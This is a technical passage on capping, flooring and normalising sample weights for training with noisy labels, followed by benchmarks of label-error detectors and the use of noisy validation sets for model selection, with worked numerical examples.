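A cap is the largest weight an example may receive, and a floor is the smallest. There are three reasons to limit weights, and they lead to different limits. First, the correct weight may have a maximum. Under the mixture model with corruption rate ε, it is 1/(1 − ε), or 1.25 at 20% corruption. Second, a calibration set of a few hundred examples is too small to support a likelihood ratio of 1,000, even if the fitted curve gives one. Third, a few very large weights make the trained model depend on a few examples, even if those weights are correct. The first limit depends only on the corruption rate, but the other two depend on the amount of data.

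### Ratios that a small calibration set can support

Suppose a calibration set has 100 clean and 100 corrupted examples, and the highest score band contains 20 of the clean ones and none of the corrupted ones. The histogram estimate of the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0, which is infinite. But corrupted examples may occasionally score this high. If 3% of them did, a sample of 100 would have none in the band about 5% of the time, so 3% is an approximate 95% upper limit on that rate. The data therefore show only that the ratio is at least about 0.20/0.03 = 6.7. With 1,000 corrupted examples and still none in the band, the upper limit would fall to 0.3% and the minimum ratio would rise to about 67.

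Weights based on the clean probability barely change at the clean end, so this uncertainty matters mainly at the suspect end. If a low band contains 20 of the 100 corrupted examples and none of the clean ones, the estimated ratio is zero and every example in the band gets a weight of zero. But these counts only imply that the ratio is probably below 0.03/0.20 = 0.15, which at 20% corruption allows a clean probability of up to 0.375. A small calibration set is therefore mainly a reason to use a floor, unless the weights are odds or raw ratios, which keep growing at the clean end.

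Forensic scientists have the same problem, because a likelihood ratio that overstates the evidence can mislead a court. Morrison and Poh, in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, compare several remedies. One of them, called empirical lower and upper bounds, replaces any ratio outside a certain range with the nearest end of the range. To find the range, it adds one hypothetical misleading example to each group and checks whether decisions based on the ratios would still be better than decisions based on a constant ratio of 1. For an upper bound t, the test reduces to

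t < (share of clean examples above t) / (share of corrupted examples above t),

where both shares include the added examples. In the highest band above, the shares become 20/101 and 1/101, so the test permits ratios up to 20. This is more generous than 6.7 because it allows for about one unseen corrupted example per hundred instead of three. By the same reasoning, the lowest band supports ratios down to 0.05. At 20% corruption, the clean probabilities then range from 0.17 to 0.99, so the lower bound acts as a floor of 0.17 on the weight.

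A hard bound gives every score beyond it the same ratio. Morrison and Poh call this a cliff-edge effect and suggest that a much more extreme score should still count as stronger evidence. They test two methods that instead shrink the ratios gradually towards 1:

- The Bayesian method replaces the two fitted normal curves with broader curves that allow for uncertainty in the means and the variance. Suppose there are ten examples per group, with means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1. A score of −3 then has a ratio of 0.0025 under the normal curves and about 0.03 under the broader ones. At 20% corruption, this raises the weight from 0.01 to 0.10.
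- Regularised logistic regression adds two artificial examples at every calibration score, one marked clean and one marked corrupted. Together, the artificial examples count as much as five real ones. They flatten the fitted line, and their influence fades as the calibration set grows. They also prevent the slope from becoming infinite when every clean example scores higher than every corrupted one. Morrison and Poh chose the number five after some preliminary simulations and concede that it is arbitrary.

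In 1,000 simulated calibration sets, each with ten scores per group, the ratios estimated without shrinkage varied widely around the true ones, especially for extreme scores. The Bayesian ratios varied less and were usually closer to 1 than the true ratios, but a substantial share still overstated the evidence. Some of the Bayesian curves were not monotone. The hard bounds were more conservative than the Bayesian method, perhaps too much so.

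Shrinking L toward 1 moves every example's clean probability toward 1 − ε, so the sample weights become more equal. With less calibration data, the shrinkage is stronger and weighted training comes closer to ordinary training.

### What a cap costs

As the derivation showed, correct weights can be very large when the chance of an error depends on the example. In a region where 98% of the photographs have wrong labels, each correctly labelled one should get a weight of 1/0.02 = 50.

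Let w be the correct weight, which averages 1 over the observed data, and let M be the cap. Training with capped weights replaces w with min(w, M). Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed model, the estimate of the clean loss from n examples then has

bias = −E[max(w − M, 0) × ℓ]

variance ≤ M/n.

The first formula gives the bias, which comes from the weight above the cap multiplied by the loss. Capping can only lower the estimated loss, by at most the share of the total weight that the cap removes. The limit on the variance in the second formula follows because min(w, M)² is never larger than M × w, and w averages 1. A higher cap shrinks the bias but raises the limit on the variance.

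In this example, 990 of 1,000 photographs have a weight of 1 and the other ten have a weight of 50. For the last row of the table, we assume that those ten have a loss of 1.0 and the others a loss of 0.1.

| | No cap | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 85 | 872 |
| Share of the weight held by the ten | 34% | 5% |
| Share of the original weight removed | 0% | 30% |
| Weighted average loss | 0.40 | 0.14 |

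The cap raises the ESS tenfold, but its effect on the model depends on whether the weights of 50 were right. If they were, training will now almost ignore the region that the ten photographs represent. If they came from a detector error, the cap keeps ten photographs from having a third of the influence on training. An error is often more likely, because to justify these weights a detector would have to find the ten correctly labelled photographs in a group of 500 while letting through no more than a few of the 490 mislabelled ones.

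### Choosing the cap when the weights are known

The best cap depends on the number of examples, n. With a fixed cap, more data reduce the variance but not the bias. If the cap grows in proportion to n, a single example can hold the same share of the total weight however large the dataset gets. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (Liang, Jiang and Fu, 2025) proves that both the bias and the variance vanish if the cap grows without limit but more slowly than n, assuming that the averaged quantity has a finite second moment under the target distribution.

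They also derive a specific cap by minimising an upper limit on the error. If the losses are bounded and the average squared weight is finite, the cap is

M = √(3n × E[w²] / ln(2/δ)),

where δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds the limit. With 100 times as much data, the cap is ten times as high. If the weights vary so much that E[w²] is infinite, but E[w^α] is finite for some α between 1 and 2, the cap grows faster, in proportion to n^(1/α).

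For the 1,000 photographs, we first divide the weights by their mean of 1.49. The average squared weight is then 11.7, and with δ = 0.01 the formula gives a cap of 81, or about 121 on the original scale. The weights of 50 are well below this cap, so the rule doesn't change them. The cap of 5 in the table is 24 times stricter, and variance alone doesn't justify it. It makes sense only if there is reason to doubt the weights, which the theory assumes are exact.

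This cap mainly protects against rare but very large errors. Without a cap, the guaranteed error is proportional to 1/√(δn) when E[w²] is finite, so reducing δ from 5% to 0.05% requires 100 times as much data for the same accuracy. With the cap, the guaranteed error depends on ln(2/δ) instead, and 2.2 times as much data is enough. Liang and colleagues construct cases in which the error without a cap is about as large as the guarantee allows, so that guarantee cannot be improved in general.

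The simulations estimated averages under one distribution from samples of another. The table compares mean squared errors for three cases. Two used beta distributions, which produce values between 0 and 1, and the third priced a portfolio of three financial options. The simpler cap uses the same formula without its optimised constant.

| Simulation | Sample size | No cap | Optimised cap | Simpler cap |
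|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, distributions far apart | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.0019 |
| Beta, distributions closer together | 50,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Option portfolio | 100,000 | about 7,000 | 50 | 114 |

Capping reduced the error by a factor of 12 when the beta distributions were far apart, but only by a factor of two when they were closer. The constant also mattered, as the optimised cap in the first row was about a seventh of the simpler one. These gains come from limiting weights that vary enormously. Weights based on the clean probability have a low maximum, so a cap can improve little under the mixture model. The simulations also estimated averages with known weights and did not train a model.

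Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019), in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, derive another rule for a setting where some labels are missing. Each example's label is recorded with a known probability Q, and the weight is 1/Q. A doctor might, for instance, give a treatment to most patients but rarely to one group, so that its effect on that group is seldom observed. Their threshold is the smallest M, with M at least 1, for which

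2M × ln(H/δ) / m ≥ the share of examples with weights above M,

where m is the number of examples and H is the number of candidate models.

Suppose that for 1% of patients, the chance that the outcome is recorded is 1/50, and that all other patients always have a recorded outcome. With 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 1 for 1,000 patients, about 5 for 10,000, and 50 for 100,000. The rule uses patients from the rare group only in the last case, when about 20 of them have recorded outcomes. With fewer, the rule excludes their outcomes because they are too noisy to be worth including.

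Yan and colleagues use "clipping" to mean giving examples above the threshold a weight of zero, instead of reducing their weights to M. Applied to detector scores, this would remove the examples with the highest weights, which are often the ones most likely to be clean. A cap is the better choice here because it preserves the order of the examples.

### Choosing the cap when the weights are estimated

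Weights for corrupted data are nearly always estimates. Wang and Goel (2026) study caps on estimated weights in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*. Their setting is conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 80%. If the mix of inputs changes between calibration and use, the method needs importance weights to reach that probability.

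A standard way to estimate the weights, least-squares importance fitting, chooses the function w that minimises

½ × (average of w² over the available data) − (average of w over data from the target distribution).

For corrupted training data, the target sample would have to be a trusted set. A few extreme weights can dominate the squared term, so the fitted function changes a lot from one sample to the next. If the function's output is capped only after fitting, the extreme weights have already influenced the fit, so Wang and Goel cap every candidate function before comparing them. They prove that the number of examples needed for an accurate fit then depends on the cap and the complexity of the candidate functions, but not on how extreme the true weights are. However, the capped problem can be much harder to optimise, because it may no longer be convex.

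Their method also measures how much the cap removes. Correct weights average exactly 1, so the removed share is

E[max(w − M, 0)] = 1 − E[min(w, M)].

If the capped weights average 0.95, the cap has removed 5% of the total weight. This check works only if the weights estimate true importance weights on their original scale. After normalisation, the average is 1 regardless of how much the cap removed.

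One of their examples shows that a cap can remove little of the total weight even when the average squared weight is infinite. Inputs x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct weight is 1/(2√x). A cap of M removes 1/(4M) of the total weight, which is 5% for a cap of 5 and 1% for a cap of 25. In the example of the 1,000 photographs, a cap of 5 removed 30%, because ten photographs far above the cap had a third of the weight.

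Wang and Goel warn against choosing the cap by cross-validation, because a high cap makes the validation score unstable, and different random splits can lead to very different caps. They suggest adding a penalty that grows with the cap, so that a higher cap is chosen only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra uncertainty.

A test of the method used iWildCam, a set of about 203,000 wildlife photographs covering 182 species, with different camera locations for calibration and testing. The prediction sets were meant to include the right species 80% of the time. Over 30 trials, the capped method stayed closer to 80% than the alternatives, including weighting without a cap. The average remained near 80% with lower caps but fell well below it with caps of 40 and 80. Raising the cap should reduce the bias, so errors in the estimated weights probably caused the drop.

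Part of this success doesn't carry over to training. Wang and Goel compensate for the removed weight by aiming for a probability slightly above 80%, but a training loss has no such adjustment. We can know that a cap removed 5% of the weight without knowing how restoring it would have changed the model.

### What a floor costs and what it buys

A floor keeps some influence for every example, including the corrupted ones. Suppose a perfect detector gives every clean example a weight of 1, and the floor f is the weight of every corrupted example. The corrupted share of the total weight is then

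εf / (1 − ε + εf).

| Floor | 10% corrupted | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 11% | 25% |

At 20% corruption, a floor of 0.1 gives corrupted examples 2.4% of the total weight, about the same as with the strict filter in the first section. A floor of 0.5 gives them 11%, more than half the 20% they have in ordinary training. Even though corrupted examples get more weight, the ESS of 10,000 examples rises from 8,000 without a floor to 8,384 with a floor of 0.1 and 9,529 with a floor of 0.5.

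A floor lets the model learn from clean examples that the detector wrongly flags as corrupted. A perfect detector would make no such mistakes, so a floor would only do harm. The floor matters most if training recomputes the scores from the current losses. Suppose the model has not yet learned an uncommon dog breed, so correctly labelled photographs of it have high losses. If their weight is zero, the model cannot learn from them, and unless it learns the breed from other photographs, their losses stay high and the detector keeps rejecting them. With a floor, they keep a little influence. If they are consistent with each other, the model can gradually learn the breed, so their losses fall and their weights rise. The same process can make a wrong label look clean if the model memorises it.

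A calibrated detector often doesn't need a separate floor. In the table of 10,000 photographs, the lowest band had a clean probability of 0.22, so a floor of 0.1 would have no effect. A floor matters when a detector assigns a clean probability near zero, and the size of the calibration set indicates whether such a low value is credible. With 100 corrupted examples in the calibration set, a band with 20 of them and no clean ones was consistent with a clean probability of up to 0.375. If the set had 1,000 examples of each kind, and the band held 200 corrupted examples and still no clean ones, the limit would be about 0.06. These are upper limits, so using them directly as weights would usually give corrupted examples too much weight. But the floor can fall as the calibration set grows, just as the cap can rise with the training set.

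Cha and Cha (2025) combine a floor and a cap on weights in trials of health apps that repeatedly randomise whether a user receives a prompt. The weights depend on the probability of receiving a prompt and become unstable when that probability is close to 0 or 1. They prove that the bias disappears in large samples if the floor falls towards zero while the cap grows without limit. They also state that limiting the weights never increases the variance of the estimate. Limiting never increases the variance of the weights themselves, but it can increase the variance of the weighted losses. For example, if corrupted examples have weights of zero and widely varying losses, they add nothing to the variance until a positive floor brings their losses back into the average.

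### The order of the steps

The steps from a score to a final weight should come in this order:

1. **Calibrate** the score into a likelihood ratio, and limit the ratio to the range that the calibration set supports.
2. **Map** the ratio to a weight, for example through the clean probability.
3. **Bound** the weight with a cap and, if needed, a floor.
4. **Normalise** by dividing every weight by the average, so that the new average is 1.

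A limit on the raw score would be arbitrary because the score has no fixed scale. The limit on the ratio reflects uncertainty about the detector, while the cap on the weight controls how much a single example can affect training.

Normalising weights after capping them can push some above the cap. Suppose 900 examples have a weight of 0.1 and 100 have a weight of 5, the cap. The average is 0.59, so dividing by it raises the weight of the 100 examples to 8.5. Capping them again would lower the average, and normalising again would push them back above the cap.

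One solution is to set the cap by limiting each example's share of the total weight, which normalisation does not change. *Distilling Importance Sampling* (Prangle, 2019) does this when training a neural network to approximate a complicated probability distribution. The method searches by repeated halving for the cap at which the largest weight is 10% of the total. Applied to the 1,000 photographs with a limit of 0.5%, this search would give a cap of 5.2. Limiting the largest share also guarantees a minimum ESS, equal to one divided by the limit. This minimum is 200 for a limit of 0.5% but only 10 for Prangle's 10%, so his setting keeps any single example from dominating but does not ensure an even spread of weight.

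Prangle compares capped weights to gradient clipping, which shrinks unusually large training steps. He argues that a capped step probably still improves the model, and that the cap will rarely take effect near the solution. The second point depends on his setting, where the weights become more equal as the network approaches its target distribution. Wrong labels don't disappear during training, so weights on corrupted data need not even out. Capping the weight also doesn't limit the size of the training step, which depends on the weight multiplied by the gradient. A suspect example with a weight of 0.5 and a very large gradient can still change the model more than a clean one with a weight of 1.

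### Normalising within a batch

Some methods normalise weights by dividing each one by the average in its training batch, so an example's weight depends on the other examples in the batch. Suppose a photograph has a weight of 0.1. In a batch with nine photographs of weight 1, the average is 0.91 and its normalised weight is 0.11. In a batch of ten photographs that all have a weight of 0.1, its normalised weight is 1. If all ten are mislabelled, the model trains on wrong labels at full weight in that step.

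The average effect depends on the batch size. Suppose 20% of the examples are suspect and have a weight of 0.1, the rest are clean and have a weight of 1, and batches are drawn at random. The table shows the average normalised weight of a suspect example divided by that of a clean one.

| Batch size | Weight of a suspect example relative to a clean one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
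| Whole training set | 0.10 |

Normalising weights within each batch cancels the weighting completely when a batch has only one example. With ten examples per batch, the average distortion is small if the batches are random. It can be much larger if a batch comes from a single source or class, because its examples tend to have similar weights. Dividing all weights by their average over the whole training set avoids the problem. If the weights change during training, using a running average over many batches has nearly the same effect.

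### Average weight and learning rate

The learning rate η determines how far each training step moves the parameters. For a batch of b examples with gradients gᵢ, plain gradient descent changes the parameters by

−η × (1/b) × Σ wᵢgᵢ.

Setting every weight to 0.5 halves the step, just as halving the learning rate would. In general, the average weight multiplies the learning rate, and the weights' relative sizes determine which examples matter most.

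The graded weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in the first section average 0.80, so training with them also lowers the effective learning rate by 20%. If the weighted model does better than an unweighted one, the lower learning rate may partly explain why. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can normalise the weights to an average of 1, or add a comparison run with every weight set to 0.80.

When the weights depend on the model's current predictions, their average changes during training. Under generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7, an untrained classifier that gives each of 100 classes a probability of 0.01 produces weights of about 0.04. If it later gives most labels a probability close to 1, the weights also approach 1, and the effective learning rate rises about 25-fold. Normalising the weights prevents this increase. It also makes early training almost the same as ordinary cross-entropy,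 since the weights are nearly equal then.

The effect is different with Adam, a widely used optimiser, because it divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. Halving every sample weight halves both the gradients and this measure, so the step stays almost the same. A sudden change in the average weight still alters the steps until the running measure adjusts. With either optimiser, the average weight also matters if the training loss includes a penalty on large parameters. Halving every sample weight halves the loss on the data but not the penalty, so the penalty counts for twice as much relative to the data.

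## Benchmarks: measuring detectors and weights when labels are noisy

Calibrating, mapping and bounding a detector score cannot add evidence to it, so a comparison of weighting methods starts with the detectors. Pickler and colleagues tested 25 detectors in 17 settings.

### Three choices behind a detector

Pickler and colleagues break a detector down into three choices:

- How to gather predictions. An in-sample detector scores each example with a classifier that trained on it. An out-of-sample detector splits the data into several parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others. This keeps the classifier from memorising the label in question, but it takes several training runs.
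- How to measure disagreement between a prediction and the given label. The options include the loss, the margin, and a yes-or-no record of whether the classifier's top class differs from the label.
- How to combine epochs, which are passes through the training data. A detector can use the last epoch alone, average the disagreement over all epochs, or average the predicted probabilities first and then compute the disagreement once.

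Averaging margins across epochs can give a different result from averaging probabilities and then computing the margin. Suppose there are two classes, and a wrong label has a margin of −1 in three epochs and +6 in a fourth, after the classifier has memorised it. The average margin is +0.75, which looks clean. The label's probability is 0.27 in the first three epochs and 0.998 in the fourth. These average to 0.45, which gives a margin of ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.2 and still looks suspect. The results differ because margins are unbounded, so one extreme epoch can move their average by any amount, while probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

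Many known detectors combine these choices. The usual small-loss method is in-sample and uses the loss in the last epoch. The detector of Pleiss and colleagues averages the margin over epochs. Nobody had previously tried averaging the probabilities and then taking the margin.

The benchmark also includes two methods that are more elaborate. *CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022) records each example's loss in every epoch, clusters the resulting curves within each class, and treats the clusters with the highest losses as mislabelled. Confident learning, the method behind the CleanLab software, sets a separate confidence threshold for each class, estimates how many labels are wrong, and flags about that many examples.

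### Results under artificial and real errors

Every detector in the benchmark flags as many examples as there are wrong labels. Pickler and colleagues then compute the false negative rate, the share of wrong labels that the detector missed. If a detector flags 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs and 1,600 of those are mislabelled, it has missed 400 of the 2,000 errors. Its rate is 20%, compared with 80% for random flags. It has also flagged 400 clean photographs, because the two kinds of mistake are equally common when there are as many flags as errors.

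The image tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial label errors, CIFAR-10 with the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected, and photographs of clothing and food with labels from the web. The artificial errors were either uniform or paired, where paired means that every mislabeled example of a class gets the same wrong label. Seven tabular datasets had uniform errors. The table gives false negative rates in percent for selected settings. The confident learning figures are for its out-of-sample "prune by noise rate" version.

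| Dataset and errors | Error rate | Loss, last epoch | Average margin | Confident learning | Margin of average probabilities | Best of all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 20% | 9.0 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, paired | 20% | 13.3 | 8.3 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 20% | 12.6 | 9.0 | 38.2 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, paired | 20% | 49.3 | 22.2 | 37.7 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
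| CIFAR-10, human majority vote | 9% | 33.9 | 23.9 | 41.6 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels | 40% | 15.8 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M, web labels | 38% | 32.3 | 29.1 | 38.3 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N, web labels | 19% | 43.8 | 37.7 | 60.1 | 35.1 | 33.1 |
| Cardiotocography, uniform | 20% | 45.4 | 31.1 | 44.2 | 30.6 | 20.9 |

The margin of average probabilities came within about two points of the best detector in all ten image settings, so it is a good default for image classifiers. On the cardiotocography data, which are recordings of fetal heart rates, however, it missed 31% of the errors, while a version of CTRL missed 21%. On a dataset of human activities, it missed 8%, while the best detector missed 4%. Pickler and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling it near-optimal in all 17 settings.

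Confident learning chooses how many labels to flag, so a fixed number of flags puts it at a disadvantage, because any flags beyond its own number are arbitrary. But it also did worse at the number it chose. On the majority-vote labels, it missed 42% of the errors, while the margin of average probabilities missed 31% with the same number of flags.

The kind of error mattered as much as the detector. On CIFAR-100, the last-epoch loss missed 13% of uniform errors and 49% of paired ones at the same error rate. Suppose a classifier has learned that 20% of the photographs of one class carry its partner's label, so it gives that label a probability of 0.2 and the true class 0.8. For a mislabelled photograph, the margin reveals the error by comparing the wrong label's score with the true class's higher score, but the loss, 1.6, is no higher than for many hard but correctly labelled photographs.

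The false negative rate also depends on the error rate. Errors look easier to detect in the worst human labels than in the majority-vote labels, but a detector is allowed to flag 40% of the images in the first case and only 9% in the second. Random flags would miss 60% of the errors in the worst labels and 91% in the majority-vote labels. The best detector missed 21% as many errors as random flags would in the worst labels and 26% as many in the majority-vote labels, a much smaller difference than the one between the raw false negative rates.

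Out-of-sample predictions improved two versions of confident learning in most settings, but generally did not help other detectors. For paired errors on CIFAR-10, they raised the average margin's false negative rate from 8% to 19%. Pickler and colleagues suggest this was because each classifier had less data to learn from, and because scores from different classifiers may not be comparable. Out-of-sample predictions did help last-epoch detectors on three tabular datasets where the in-sample classifier had memorised many wrong labels.

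Using checked labels to choose the epochs helped little. Checking 10% of the training examples reduced the share of errors that the margin of average probabilities missed in the worst human labels from 12.6% to 11.5%. A very small checked set could make detection worse. On a mushroom dataset, choosing the epochs with 1% of about 5,900 examples raised the share of missed errors from 0.2% to 12%.

All these detectors need the correct labels of a class to outnumber the wrong ones, or at least to form a clearer pattern. One class in Clothing1M has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most detectors did no better than chance on it.

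### What perfect relabelling leaves out

Pickler and colleagues assume that an expert relabels every flagged example correctly. Flagging a clean example then wastes some of the expert's time but leaves the training data unchanged. Under weighting, the same mistake reduces the example's influence on the model. On the majority-vote labels, the best detector missed about 1,050 of the 4,500 errors and flagged about 1,050 clean images. Relabelling the flagged images would leave 50,000 images with 2.1% mislabelled. Deleting them would leave 45,500 with 2.3% mislabelled, and would also lose about 1,050 correctly labelled images, which are probably unusual ones.

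They also argue that imperfect relabelling would not change the ranking of the detectors, as long as the expert's mistakes don't depend on which detector flagged the example. This argument doesn't apply to weighting, because two detectors with the same false negative rate can flag different clean examples, and losing 1,050 pictures of ordinary cars harms a model less than losing 1,050 pictures of rare dog breeds.

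George and colleagues trained about three million models on text and tabular data and found only a mild correlation between how well a detector ranked the examples and how well a classifier performed after filtering. Most filters also reduced the smallest class's share of the data. However, filtering each class separately, which preserves the class shares, brought no consistent improvement, so class balance alone doesn't explain why good rankings often fail to produce good classifiers.

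### Measures that can compare weights

The usual measure of a ranking is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen clean example has a higher score than a randomly chosen corrupted one, with ties counting half. For the three score bands of the 10,000 photographs, the AUC is 0.91. Any strictly increasing map from score to weight preserves the order of the examples and therefore the AUC, so the AUC can't distinguish between such maps. The false negative rate at a fixed number of flags can't distinguish between them either. The table applies four sets of weights to the high, middle and low bands.

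| Weights | AUC | Corrupted share of the weight | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.91 | 19.8% | 9,999 |
| 0.97, 0.50, 0.22 (clean probability) | 0.91 | 8.8% | 8,774 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.91 | 6.8% | 8,360 |
| 1, 0.25, 0.01 | 0.91 | 4.1% | 7,790 |

The first set is almost the same as ordinary training and the last is close to a strict filter. They have the same AUC but differ on four other measures.

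Calibration loss, the part of Cllr that recalibration could remove, measures how well the likelihood ratios behind the weights match the observed frequencies. It does not evaluate how those ratios are then mapped to weights or capped.

The corrupted share of the total weight extends label precision, a standard measure for filters, to graded weights. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines label precision as the share of selected examples with correct labels, so for weights of 0 and 1 the corrupted share is one minus the precision. For graded weights, an evaluator can draw examples with probability proportional to their weights and check their labels. The fraction with wrong labels is an unbiased estimate of the corrupted share. With 400 draws and a true share of 6.8%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

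Benchmarks should report the effective sample size (ESS) alongside the corrupted share, but the overall ESS can hide a problem in a single class. Suppose nine classes of 1,000 photographs each have weights of 1, but in a tenth class of 1,000, 20 photographs have a weight of 1 and 980 have a weight of 0.02. The overall ESS is about 9,060, while the tenth class has an ESS of 77 and holds only 0.4% of the total weight, compared with 10% with equal weights. We need both the ESS and the weight share of each class, because giving all 1,000 photographs in the tenth class a weight of 0.01 would restore its ESS to 1,000 but reduce its weight share further.

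The final criterion is performance on a clean test set, which should include accuracy for each class so that harm to small groups is easier to see. *AlleNoise* (2024), a text-classification benchmark with real label errors, also measures how often the model predicts the wrong label attached to validation examples known to be mislabelled. The model was not trained on these examples, so a high rate means that it has learned the pattern behind the errors and not just memorised individual ones. If weighting works, this rate should fall.

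### Choosing a model with noisy validation labels

Developers often lack a clean validation set and choose models by their accuracy on noisy labels. Under uniform noise this can work. Let a be a model's clean accuracy, K the number of classes and ρ the flip rate. A correct prediction matches the noisy label if the label did not flip. A wrong prediction matches if the label happened to flip to the class the model chose. The noisy accuracy is therefore

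a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ/(K − 1).

With ten classes and a flip rate of 0.4, clean accuracies of 80% and 81% fall to 48.9% and 49.4% when measured on the noisy labels. The order is preserved, but the one-point gain shrinks to 0.56 points. On 5,000 validation examples, each noisy accuracy has a standard error of 0.71 points, which is larger than the gain.

Testing both models on the same examples reduces the error in the measured difference between their accuracies. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of the images, with the better model right on 5.5% of all images and the other right on 4.5%. With 5,000 clean labels, the one-point difference has a standard error of 0.45 points, so the worse model would score higher about 1% of the time. With 5,000 noisy labels, the difference shrinks to 0.56 points with a standard error of 0.36, and the worse model would score higher about 6% of the time. It would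 take about 10,400 noisy labels to match the reliability of the 5,000 clean ones.

More validation data cannot help if label noise gives the worse model a higher score. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and they are flipped for 30% of the 6,000 animals and 5% of the 4,000 vehicles. A true accuracy of a is then measured, on average, as 0.3 + 0.4a on animals and 0.05 + 0.9a on vehicles. Classifying one more animal correctly therefore raises the expected score less than half as much as classifying one more vehicle correctly.

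| | Animals, clean labels | Vehicles, clean labels | All, clean labels | All, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 85% | 90.4% | 73.2% |
| Model B | 85% | 96% | 89.4% | 75.0% |

Model A is better by one point, but it scores almost two points below model B on the noisy labels. If the flip rates are known, we can correct for this by changing how much each prediction counts. For a photograph labelled "animal", a matching prediction counts 1.46 and any other counts −0.46. For the label "vehicle", the values are 1.08 and −0.08. The averages over the noisy data are then 90.4% for model A and 89.4% for model B, the same as with clean labels.

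The reversal can be much larger if label errors depend on the example. Suppose two models are both 95% accurate on the 8,000 sharp photographs, but one is 90% accurate on the 2,000 blurred ones and the other 20%. Their accuracies on clean labels are 94% and 80%. If there are two classes, and 60% of the blurred photographs and 10% of the sharp ones are mislabeled, their accuracies on the noisy labels are 77% and 80%. A weighting method that kept the model from learning the label errors on blurred photographs would look harmful when scored on the noisy labels.

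### How far theory and experiments support noisy validation

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under class-dependent noise, a perfect classifier has the highest possible noisy accuracy if every class keeps its own label more often than it takes any other. That maximum is one minus the corruption rate. An imperfect classifier's clean error is at most the amount its noisy accuracy falls below that maximum, divided by the smallest gap between a class's chance of keeping its label and its chance of flipping to any one other class.

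For the animals and vehicles, the maximum noisy accuracy is 80% and the smallest gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Model B falls 5.0 points short of that maximum, so its clean error is at most 12.6%, and it is actually 10.6%. Model A falls 6.8 points short, so its clean error is at most 17.1%, and it is actually 9.6%. Both limits hold, but the better model has the looser one because the theorem is about the perfect classifier and does not rank imperfect ones.

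Chen and colleagues also conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable. In their example with 1,000 labels, there is a 99% probability that the true accuracy on the noisy distribution is at most 4.8 points below the measured accuracy. That is precise enough to detect a failed training run, but many comparisons between weighting methods involve smaller differences.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove that no similar guarantee covers the ranking of arbitrary models. The best model on noisy labels is guaranteed to be the best on clean labels only when the noise is uniform and the true class remains the most common label. As an example, they trained decision trees on data with 42% paired errors. The tree depth with the highest accuracy on noisy labels had a clean accuracy 18% below the best available.

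Neural networks did much better in Toner and Storkey's experiments, which covered ten noisy image datasets and six loss functions and used accuracy on noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training. In 93% of the combinations of dataset and loss function, the result was at least as good as stopping with clean validation labels, or the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This criterion is lenient with only three runs per combination. In one case, average accuracy was 54% with noisy stopping and 75% with clean stopping, but the noisy runs varied so much that the ranges overlapped.

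The two stopping rules can also give similar results when training to the end would have been better. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric errors, generalized cross-entropy reached 82.5% with noisy stopping, 82.1% with clean stopping and 86.3% when training continued to the end.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) points to another drawback of validation sets. Larger sets made model selection more accurate, but the advantage of a stopping rule that needed no validation set was greatest over large sets and at high noise rates. This is probably because examples held out for validation cannot be used for training.

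Choosing a filter with noisy validation labels is harder than choosing when to stop training. George and colleagues used validation labels with errors from the same automatic rules as the training set to choose what share of examples to delete. They usually ended up deleting nothing, and the resulting classifiers were no better than those trained without filtering. With clean validation labels, filtering improved performance most of the time. If a rule labels every review containing "pleasant" as positive, a model that has learned the rule scores well on the noisy validation set, and removing those reviews from training lowers that score.

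The two results are compatible. Noisy validation is a reasonable way to choose a stopping time, because a version of the network that has memorised individual wrong labels also does worse on new noisy labels. But it is a poor way to decide how strongly to weight, because the weights affect whether the model learns a pattern in the errors, and a model that learns the pattern scores better on noisy labels.

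### Weighting the validation set

Detector scores can also be used to give suspect validation examples less weight, but this is circular if the same detector produced the training weights.

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, and 100 of them show uncommon breeds that the detector wrongly flags as mislabelled. It gives those 100 a weight of 0.05 and the others a weight of 1. The same detector has also down-weighted these breeds in training.

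| | Common photographs | Uncommon breeds | True accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted training | 92% | 80% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| Weighted training | 93% | 20% | 85.7% | 92.6% |

Weighted training has lowered accuracy by five points, but it looks like an improvement on the weighted validation set because the same detector mistake that harmed the model also distorts the validation result.

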